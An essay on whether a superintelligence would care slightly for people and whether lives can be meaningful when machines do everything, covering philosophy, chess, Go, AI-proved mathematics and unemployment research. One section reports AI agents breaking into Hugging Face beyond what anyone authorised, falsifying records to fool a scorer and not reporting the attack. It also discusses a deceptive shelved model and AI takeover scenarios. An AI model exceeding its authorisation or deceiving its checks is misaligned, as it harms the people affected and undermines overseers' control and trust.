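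Even if an intelligent, uncaring mind is possible, greater intelligence could tend to bring greater kindness. Human history offers mixed evidence. As people learned more about the world, many countries abolished slavery and judicial torture, but people also invented factory farming. The reformers already cared about some people and came to see that others had the same claim to their concern. If moral progress works this way, intelligence could expand an AI's slight concern for people but not create it, so even small preferences in the first AIs would matter a great deal.

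An AI that cared about people a little might also lose that concern as it reflected. Oliver Habryka, who debated this with Christiano, expects an AI's idea of kindness to stop making sense to it as it comes to understand the world better. He compares this to people giving up offerings to the gods of the sky and the harvest because they no longer thought "gods" described anything real, not because they had become crueller to them. A superintelligence might similarly decide that "what humans want" was a confused idea, or that it had no reason to favour the beings who happened to exist already over better ones it could make. Christiano doubts that people would lose nearly all their concern for existing creatures if they thought for longer, and sees no strong reason to expect it of an AI.

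He takes more seriously the argument that training would eventually remove an AI's kindness if kindness often lowered its score. Evolution shaped human kindness when people weren't clever enough to notice every case where it didn't benefit them, whereas companies keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But Christiano points out that much of the training rewards AIs for treating people well, and that they learn by imitating humans, who are at least a little kind. People can partly observe what training produces.

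### What AI agents seemed to want in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers, including Greenblatt, examine the agents' messages and private reasoning. The researchers published their findings in August through METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

The agents were taking a test that required them to break into programs and retrieve a hidden flag. Because of a mistake, many of the tasks were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents soon found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done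 so to find out how the scorer worked.

The investigators had an AI model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help fellow agents or the group. None of the motives on the list was a wish to hurt anyone. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely.

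Many agents made sacrifices for the others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then concluded that its own prospects were close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, calls this "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and says she hadn't expected it.

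Their concern for people outside the group was much weaker. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone had authorised, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but first asked the other agents to agree. It dropped the idea after one of them vetoed the email as social engineering, or manipulating a person. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One went ahead with this reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

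The agents' conduct gives Christiano some support. Presumably nobody at OpenAI set out to make agents sacrifice themselves for one another, so training can produce small, unplanned attachments. The vetoed email also looks like slight care, since the agents respected a stranger when this hardly interfered with their goal and ignored such scruples when it did. But reporting the attack would also have taken little effort, and none of the agents tried. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Yudkowsky and Soares could also point out that the altruism was directed at other AIs rather than people.

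The agents showed little sign of wanting to deceive humans. They worked hard to falsify their records, but they did it to fool the scorer. Cotra finds this only slightly comforting, because they could easily have used the same methods on people. She thinks another jump of this size in the scale and ambition of such behaviour could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company.

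In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release because it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to what users had authorised.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is more reassuring about the company's own models. It argues that they are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults in their aims that affect everything they do. In October, METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's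 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

These cases show that companies can't yet reliably give an AI the motives they intend. They are much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would want. Anthropic itself says that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it realises. Good behaviour from a weak system is also poor evidence of care, because an indifferent system that depended on people would have reason to behave well too. Yudkowsky and Soares add that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice. It may act nicely for quite different reasons, which may stop applying once it has more options.

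Bad behaviour is also poor evidence of complete indifference. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal that mattered a great deal to them, and if they had also cared about people a billionth as much, it would not have changed what they did. Such slight care would affect the behaviour only of a system that had nearly everything it wanted and could spare people at almost no loss to itself. No existing AI is in that position, so we can learn from present systems whether training produces strong care for people, but hardly anything about whether it produces slight care.

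### Survival, comfort and a say

If a superintelligence cared about people only slightly, its treatment of them would depend on how much it cared. Greenblatt estimates that it could keep everyone alive as computer simulations using about a trillionth of its resources, and perhaps less. Keeping their bodies alive would take more, and preserving the Earth more still, though probably under a billionth. So a machine that cared only a little might boil the oceans and keep Ruth in a shelter, or scan her brain and run the copy. Redwood Research counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Ruth might reasonably refuse, but a machine that cared so little about her might upload her without asking.

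A superintelligence that cared about people's comfort could easily provide it. Giving eight billion people a thousand times the energy their bodies run on would take about two trillionths of the Sun's output. But an AI could want people not to die without wanting them to live well. A hypothetical AI that loses a point for each person it kills could meet its goal by giving everyone a bunk and three plain meals a day. If it also values a star at 1,000 points under its own control but only 10 under human control, it would never give people one.

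An AI that cared about people slightly might leave them free to run their own lives, if it respected boundaries and didn't try to improve them. They could hold elections and argue over local matters such as the water supply in whatever space it left them. It would probably still stop them from building another AI, and perhaps from leaving that space.

An AI that cared about people only a little would give them almost no say over what it did. It would grant their wishes only when doing so took almost nothing. If they asked it to stop expanding, it would weigh a billionth of its concern against everything else it wanted. They also couldn't make it care more. If it later found that sparing them would delay it by a year instead of a month, they would survive only if its slight preference for sparing them was strong enough to outweigh a delay twelve times as long.

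Yudkowsky and Soares think a small enclosure of happy humans would still be a tragedy, because people could otherwise have filled the stars with life. Christiano also cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, and he thinks an AI takeover would be unacceptable whether the chance of billions of deaths was 10%, 50% or 90%. But a commenter on Soares's essay argues that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so the difference between an AI that cares a little and one that doesn't care at all would be enormous to them.

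## Whether a life can be meaningful when nobody needs what you do

Suppose a superintelligence spared Ruth, fed her and left her alone. She would have decades to fill, and nobody would depend on her work. Philosophers disagree about whether such a life could have much meaning. On Metz's theory, which Hammerton used against Bostrom, it would not, because she would produce nothing good that a machine wouldn't have produced anyway. Other philosophers find meaning in loving people, understanding things, playing or becoming excellent at something, and none of these obviously requires anyone else to need the result.

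### Loving something worth loving

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) takes a position between these two. She thinks meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to care about something worth caring about and act on it, such as by creating, protecting or honouring it. Someone who happily smokes cannabis all day doesn't have a meaningful life, because the activity is worthless. A conscript who does valuable work may not have one either, if he takes no pride in it.

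Wolf's main example is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and injected him with a substance that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would make his life good. Wolf disagrees because his efforts still achieve nothing. She argues that he must now be either deluded about stone-rolling or too dull to notice that it is pointless. She then supposes that the stone happens to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town. If Sisyphus doesn't know or care about the town, this doesn't make his life more meaningful.

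For Wolf, usefulness isn't enough to make a life meaningful, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either. She says useful activities are better candidates for giving life meaning, but she also treats philosophy and basketball as having value that doesn't depend on any one person's interest in them. People want to see their lives as good from a viewpoint other than their own, and to belong to a community, even an imagined one, that shares their values. Ruth could have both by playing the cello in a village quartet, even though a machine could play every part better.

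One objection is that somebody has to explain why basketball is worthwhile and Sudoku isn't. Wolf raises this herself and admits that she has no theory of objective value. The lack of one would matter more in a world without needs, because usefulness is the easiest way to tell that an activity is worth doing. People there would have to defend almost everything they did on other grounds.

Wolf's own examples of love raise a harder problem. She describes staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume, because she wants the wings to stand out at a good angle. She does it for her daughter's sake and would rather be asleep. If a machine could make better wings in a minute, a mother who cared only about the wings would use the machine and go to bed. Wolf could still sew them herself, but she would need a different reason. Perhaps her daughter wants wings that her mother made, as Ben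 wanted a cake that Ann had baked. Wolf's reason for visiting her irritable brother in hospital, her other example, is less likely to change, since he presumably wants his sister there and not just a visitor.

### Machines that live people's lives for them

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a device that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks most people wouldn't plug in for life, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

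He then invents further machines to meet these complaints. A "transformation machine" would make you brave or witty. A "result machine" would produce in the world whatever result you would have produced. If Ruth was going to feed a hundred people, it would feed them for her. A benevolent superintelligence could be a result machine for everybody at once. Nozick finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about these machines. He suggests that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality, and that no machine can do this for them.

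Nozick's argument is a strong objection to the Tuesday on which a machine chose all of Ruth's pleasures. It is a much weaker objection to a life without needs, because Ruth could refuse the machine's help, plant her own beans and be in full contact with reality. A later version of the text (1989) also mentions a wish to alter reality and create something new, and it is doubtful whether she could fully satisfy that. She could do so on a small scale, since nobody else would have planted that garden, but she could hardly add to medicine or physics if the machine had already made the discoveries.

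People's refusal to plug in may also show less than Nozick thought. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and to say whether they would leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick believed, nearly all should have left, so some of the reluctance to plug in may be a reluctance to give up the life one has. Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, suspects that Nozick's passage is like a Rorschach inkblot, in which different readers find different arguments. Nozick could answer that contact with reality is valuable whether or not people want it, but he would then need another argument for its value.

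### A utopia of games

Bostrom counts artificial purpose as one of several goods that would survive in a solved world, but Bernard Suits thought play would be the only one. *The Grasshopper* (Suits, 2014), a dialogue first published in 1978, defines playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In Suits's Utopia, machines do all the work, nobody lacks anything and scientists have nothing left to discover. A man who likes carpentry can still build a house, but he could get one by asking, so his carpentry has become a game. Suits concludes that games are the ideal of existence, because people would still choose to play them when they no longer had to do anything.

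Erspamer and Ridge find a contradiction in this. A game needs rules that make players use inefficient means, but Suits defines inefficiency in a way that rules it out in Utopia, so Utopia could contain no games. This is a problem for Suits's definitions more than for anyone's actual future, because even if a superintelligence provided for Ruth, her time would be limited, and walking to the summit would take more of it than flying there. Suits also claims that people in Utopia would have no use for art. Archer and Wildman reject this in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia* because some games are also artworks.

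Suits raises a better objection near the end of his own book. The Grasshopper worries that most people wouldn't find life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful, and that they might have to hide from themselves that they were playing. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher's blog, describes Utopian games as "ultimately inconsequential", because nothing of value depends on who wins.

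That is true of the result, but players can still need one another. If Ruth joins a five-a-side football team and stays in bed on Saturday, four people have to play short-handed. The league could allow robot substitutes, but most players would probably vote against them. Team games therefore create a small number of roles in which people are needed, though only among those who already agree that the match matters.

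### Losing work without losing everything else

Danaher (2019) welcomes the end of jobs, arguing in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who think they enjoy it. But he worries that automation in the rest of life could block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, take over people's attention and manipulate them. It could also turn them into "moral patients", who passively receive good things and no longer bring about change themselves.

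He considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to stay relevant, but he doubts that this would be practical or as attractive as it sounds. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people invent and play games and explore virtual realities more absorbing than any that exist now. He admits that this looks at first like giving up, but argues that much of what people call virtual is real, and much of what they call real is virtual. When Ruth beats her sister at chess on a screen, her win is real even though no wooden pieces move. Unlike the person in Nozick's tank, she chose her own moves and played a real opponent.

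This answers the charge of illusion fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the threats on Danaher's own list. Whoever runs the virtual world can change its rules, watch everyone in it and decide what they see. People who had moved their lives into it would be easier to manipulate and would have little power to resist. They would also remain passive about everything outside it, including whether its servers kept running. Someone who thinks that meaning requires making a difference to the real world would say that Danaher had made the loss of meaning pleasant but had not replaced it.

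### Being second best and being unnecessary

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that it is very probably a mistake to think a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to trouble them much. He enjoys video games, swimming and trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and doesn't mind that other people are much better. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a difficult project, as they do now when they try to become film actors. Hunter-gatherers might have wrongly thought that a life without hunting, like ours, would be pointless.

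Amodei later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that society must break the link between producing economic value and a sense of self-worth, and might do so badly. He also described a future he fears, where AI systems "puppet" people by watching everything they do and telling them what to do and say. Such lives might go well in many ways but would lack freedom and "any pride of accomplishment". He evidently thinks people must direct their own lives but don't have to be needed.

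The trouble with Amodei's first argument is that someone can be worse than others at a job and still be needed. A village needs its doctor even if she isn't the best in the world, because the best doctor is busy elsewhere. Amodei grants that people can contribute in this way today, but he expects AI to end this eventually. He then cites his enjoyment of cycling and video games. But he has a very demanding job, and he may enjoy an evening on a bicycle partly because of how he spent the day. His examples show that people can enjoy doing something badly, but not that a whole life could consist of such things.

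### Chess and Go after the machines won

Nobody has yet lived in a society that didn't need its members. The nearest evidence comes from people who lost one kind of usefulness or superiority while their families, friends and employers still needed them in other ways. This evidence can show how people respond to a partial loss, but not whether they could bear a complete one.

Chess players have lived with superior machines for decades. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone, but people have kept playing. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, although many of those accounts are inactive, and lockdowns and a popular television series had drawn in many beginners.

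The best players also seem to have improved. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, in 1999, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. The rise probably reflects better moves. Ratings only measure players against one another, so they could rise without anybody playing better, but *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compared moves from different decades with a strong program's evaluations and found little or no inflation.

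The evidence on quality is more direct for Go. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances compared with the move the program would have played. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more previously untried moves, and these became more likely to be good.

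So people don't necessarily stop striving for excellence when they can't match a machine, though some do. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Shin and colleagues measured how well professionals played, not how they felt about it. We also can't learn much from the study about being unnecessary, because nobody had needed a good Go move before 2016 either. Players lost their place at the top, but they kept their opponents, pupils, sponsors and fans.

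### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is a better test than Go of whether work can be meaningful when nobody needs it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) points out that Go professionals can keep competing however strong the machines become, because Go is a contest between people. Mathematics is cumulative, so once somebody has proved a theorem, nobody else needs to prove it.

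On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-written results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had posed to its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). It classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of human thinking. By early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period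 from 1992 to 2025.

Some of these problems had been people's life's work. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent many years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), writes that their nine-year-old son taunted her by saying a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. She thought OpenAI's proof was so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help. But she could feel vindicated, because she had always believed the conjecture when many colleagues doubted it. She could also imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

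Other people were also torn. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes "a complicated mix of feelings" after an AI solved a problem that had taken up a couple of years of Yuen's doctorate and led to some of the work he is proudest of. Aaronson (2026) joked in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI's proof in November of the conjecture named after him showed he had been right and that people should listen to him more. Two weeks later, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved another major conjecture on the same day, he wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he doesn't even like alcohol much.

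Some of the hurt came from not being first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone because they had heard rumours of an AI proof. Lederman's example of the aliens who discovered penicillin suggests that people could learn to care less about priority. But many mathematicians were grieving for more than lost priority. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting short reactions and later published them as *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Henry Wilton wrote that open problems are a resource that mathematicians have built up over decades or centuries, and that these problems give the community structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years mastering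 the subject.

Nicholas Williams answered in the same collection that "the end goal must always be human understanding", though he thought the change was sad for those who like solving problems. The geometer William Thurston had made much the same point. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes him as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. If this is right, people still have a great deal to do, since having 17 million lines of code hardly helps a person understand the Riemann hypothesis.

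This is probably the best hope for mathematics, but it would make mathematics a different profession. A proof can serve everyone at once, while understanding mainly benefits the person who has it and those they teach. Teaching may not remain a human job either. When Moshkovitz couldn't find the key claims in OpenAI's paper, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which assembled them from different parts of the text. If AI systems become the best at both proving and explaining theorems, a mathematician will study a theorem for much the same reason that Ruth plays the cello. On Wolf's view that could still be a meaningful way to live, but someone who had hoped to add to human knowledge might reasonably not want it.

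The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have already started to ask for understanding as well as results. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, and an author must explain each one on video. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as usual. The video requirement gives somebody a reason to understand each paper, but that reason comes from a rule people made, like the rule that golfers must use clubs.

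These reactions came within days or weeks of a shock, from people who chose to write about it, so they are poor evidence of how mathematicians will feel in ten years. The mathematicians were also still needed. They still had students, salaries and colleagues. People had chosen the machines' problems, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits the Riemann proof to Alpöge's "judicious and patient prompting". A system that chose its own questions and needed no prompts would leave mathematicians with less to do.

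In the laboratory sciences, AI seems so far to have given people more to do. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain in September. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that testing and checking become the bottleneck as AI speeds up some stages of research. These self-reported figures fit the view that automating part of a job makes the rest of it more valuable, but they can't show what happens once robots can run the experiments too.

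### What people lose when they lose their jobs

Research on unemployment covers far more people than the research on mathematicians. But most people who lose their work also lose their income, so it can be hard to separate the effects of poverty from the effects of lacking a purpose.

The classic study is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village of 1,486 people that depended on a textile factory. After the factory closed, about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in regular work. People did less with their free time once they had more of it, which the researchers had not expected. Loans from the village library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging for them. Watching the main street from a window, the researchers saw that most of the men stopped at least twice as they walked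 along it, while few of the women did.

The difference between men and women is the most useful finding here. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had children to feed and houses to run on less money, so their days kept a structure that the men's had lost. This suggests that being needed at home protected them from some of the damage, although they might just have been too busy to stop and chat.

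Poverty did some of the harm. Jahoda and colleagues sorted families by their attitude, and the groups that coped worse were also poorer. Families they called unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while the resigned had 30, the despairing 25 and the apathetic 19. A rich society that supported everyone could prevent the suffering that came from poverty.

Later research shows that money isn't the whole explanation. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) followed the same Germans over several years and found that losing a job reduced their life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could account for. The most direct test is in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, for which Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same amount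 of money without work, or neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than money alone did. Afterwards, 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay.

The researchers paid both groups equally, so income can't explain that difference, but the refugees may have valued the work for several other reasons. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a daily structure, company outside the family, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. A choir that rehearsed every morning could provide most of these without anybody needing the music. The camp also offered little else to do, so even a dull task might have been a relief.

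Another German study suggests that some of the unhappiness depends on what other people expect. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb looked at people who were unemployed just before they retired. Their life satisfaction rose substantially when they became pensioners, although they had no job before or after. People who retired straight from work changed little on average. This is probably because society expects unemployed people to work but doesn't expect pensioners to. The study is the best evidence for Amodei's claim that people could separate self-worth from economic value, since a change of label seems to have partly separated the two.

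Lottery winners show what happens when people get money without losing their jobs. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had won less. An earlier Swedish study by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that winners reduced their earnings each year by only about 1% of the prize, so most of them can't have stopped doing useful work. They may have kept working because they liked their jobs or because the prize wasn't big enough to live on.

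Retirement is closer to what Ruth would face. Many pensioners are content although no employer wants them, which is a serious problem for the view that a good life requires a needed job. But a contented pensioner can usually look back on forty years of work, and she may have grandchildren to collect from school. A child born after superintelligence had taken over every task would never have a career, and a machine could collect her grandchildren.
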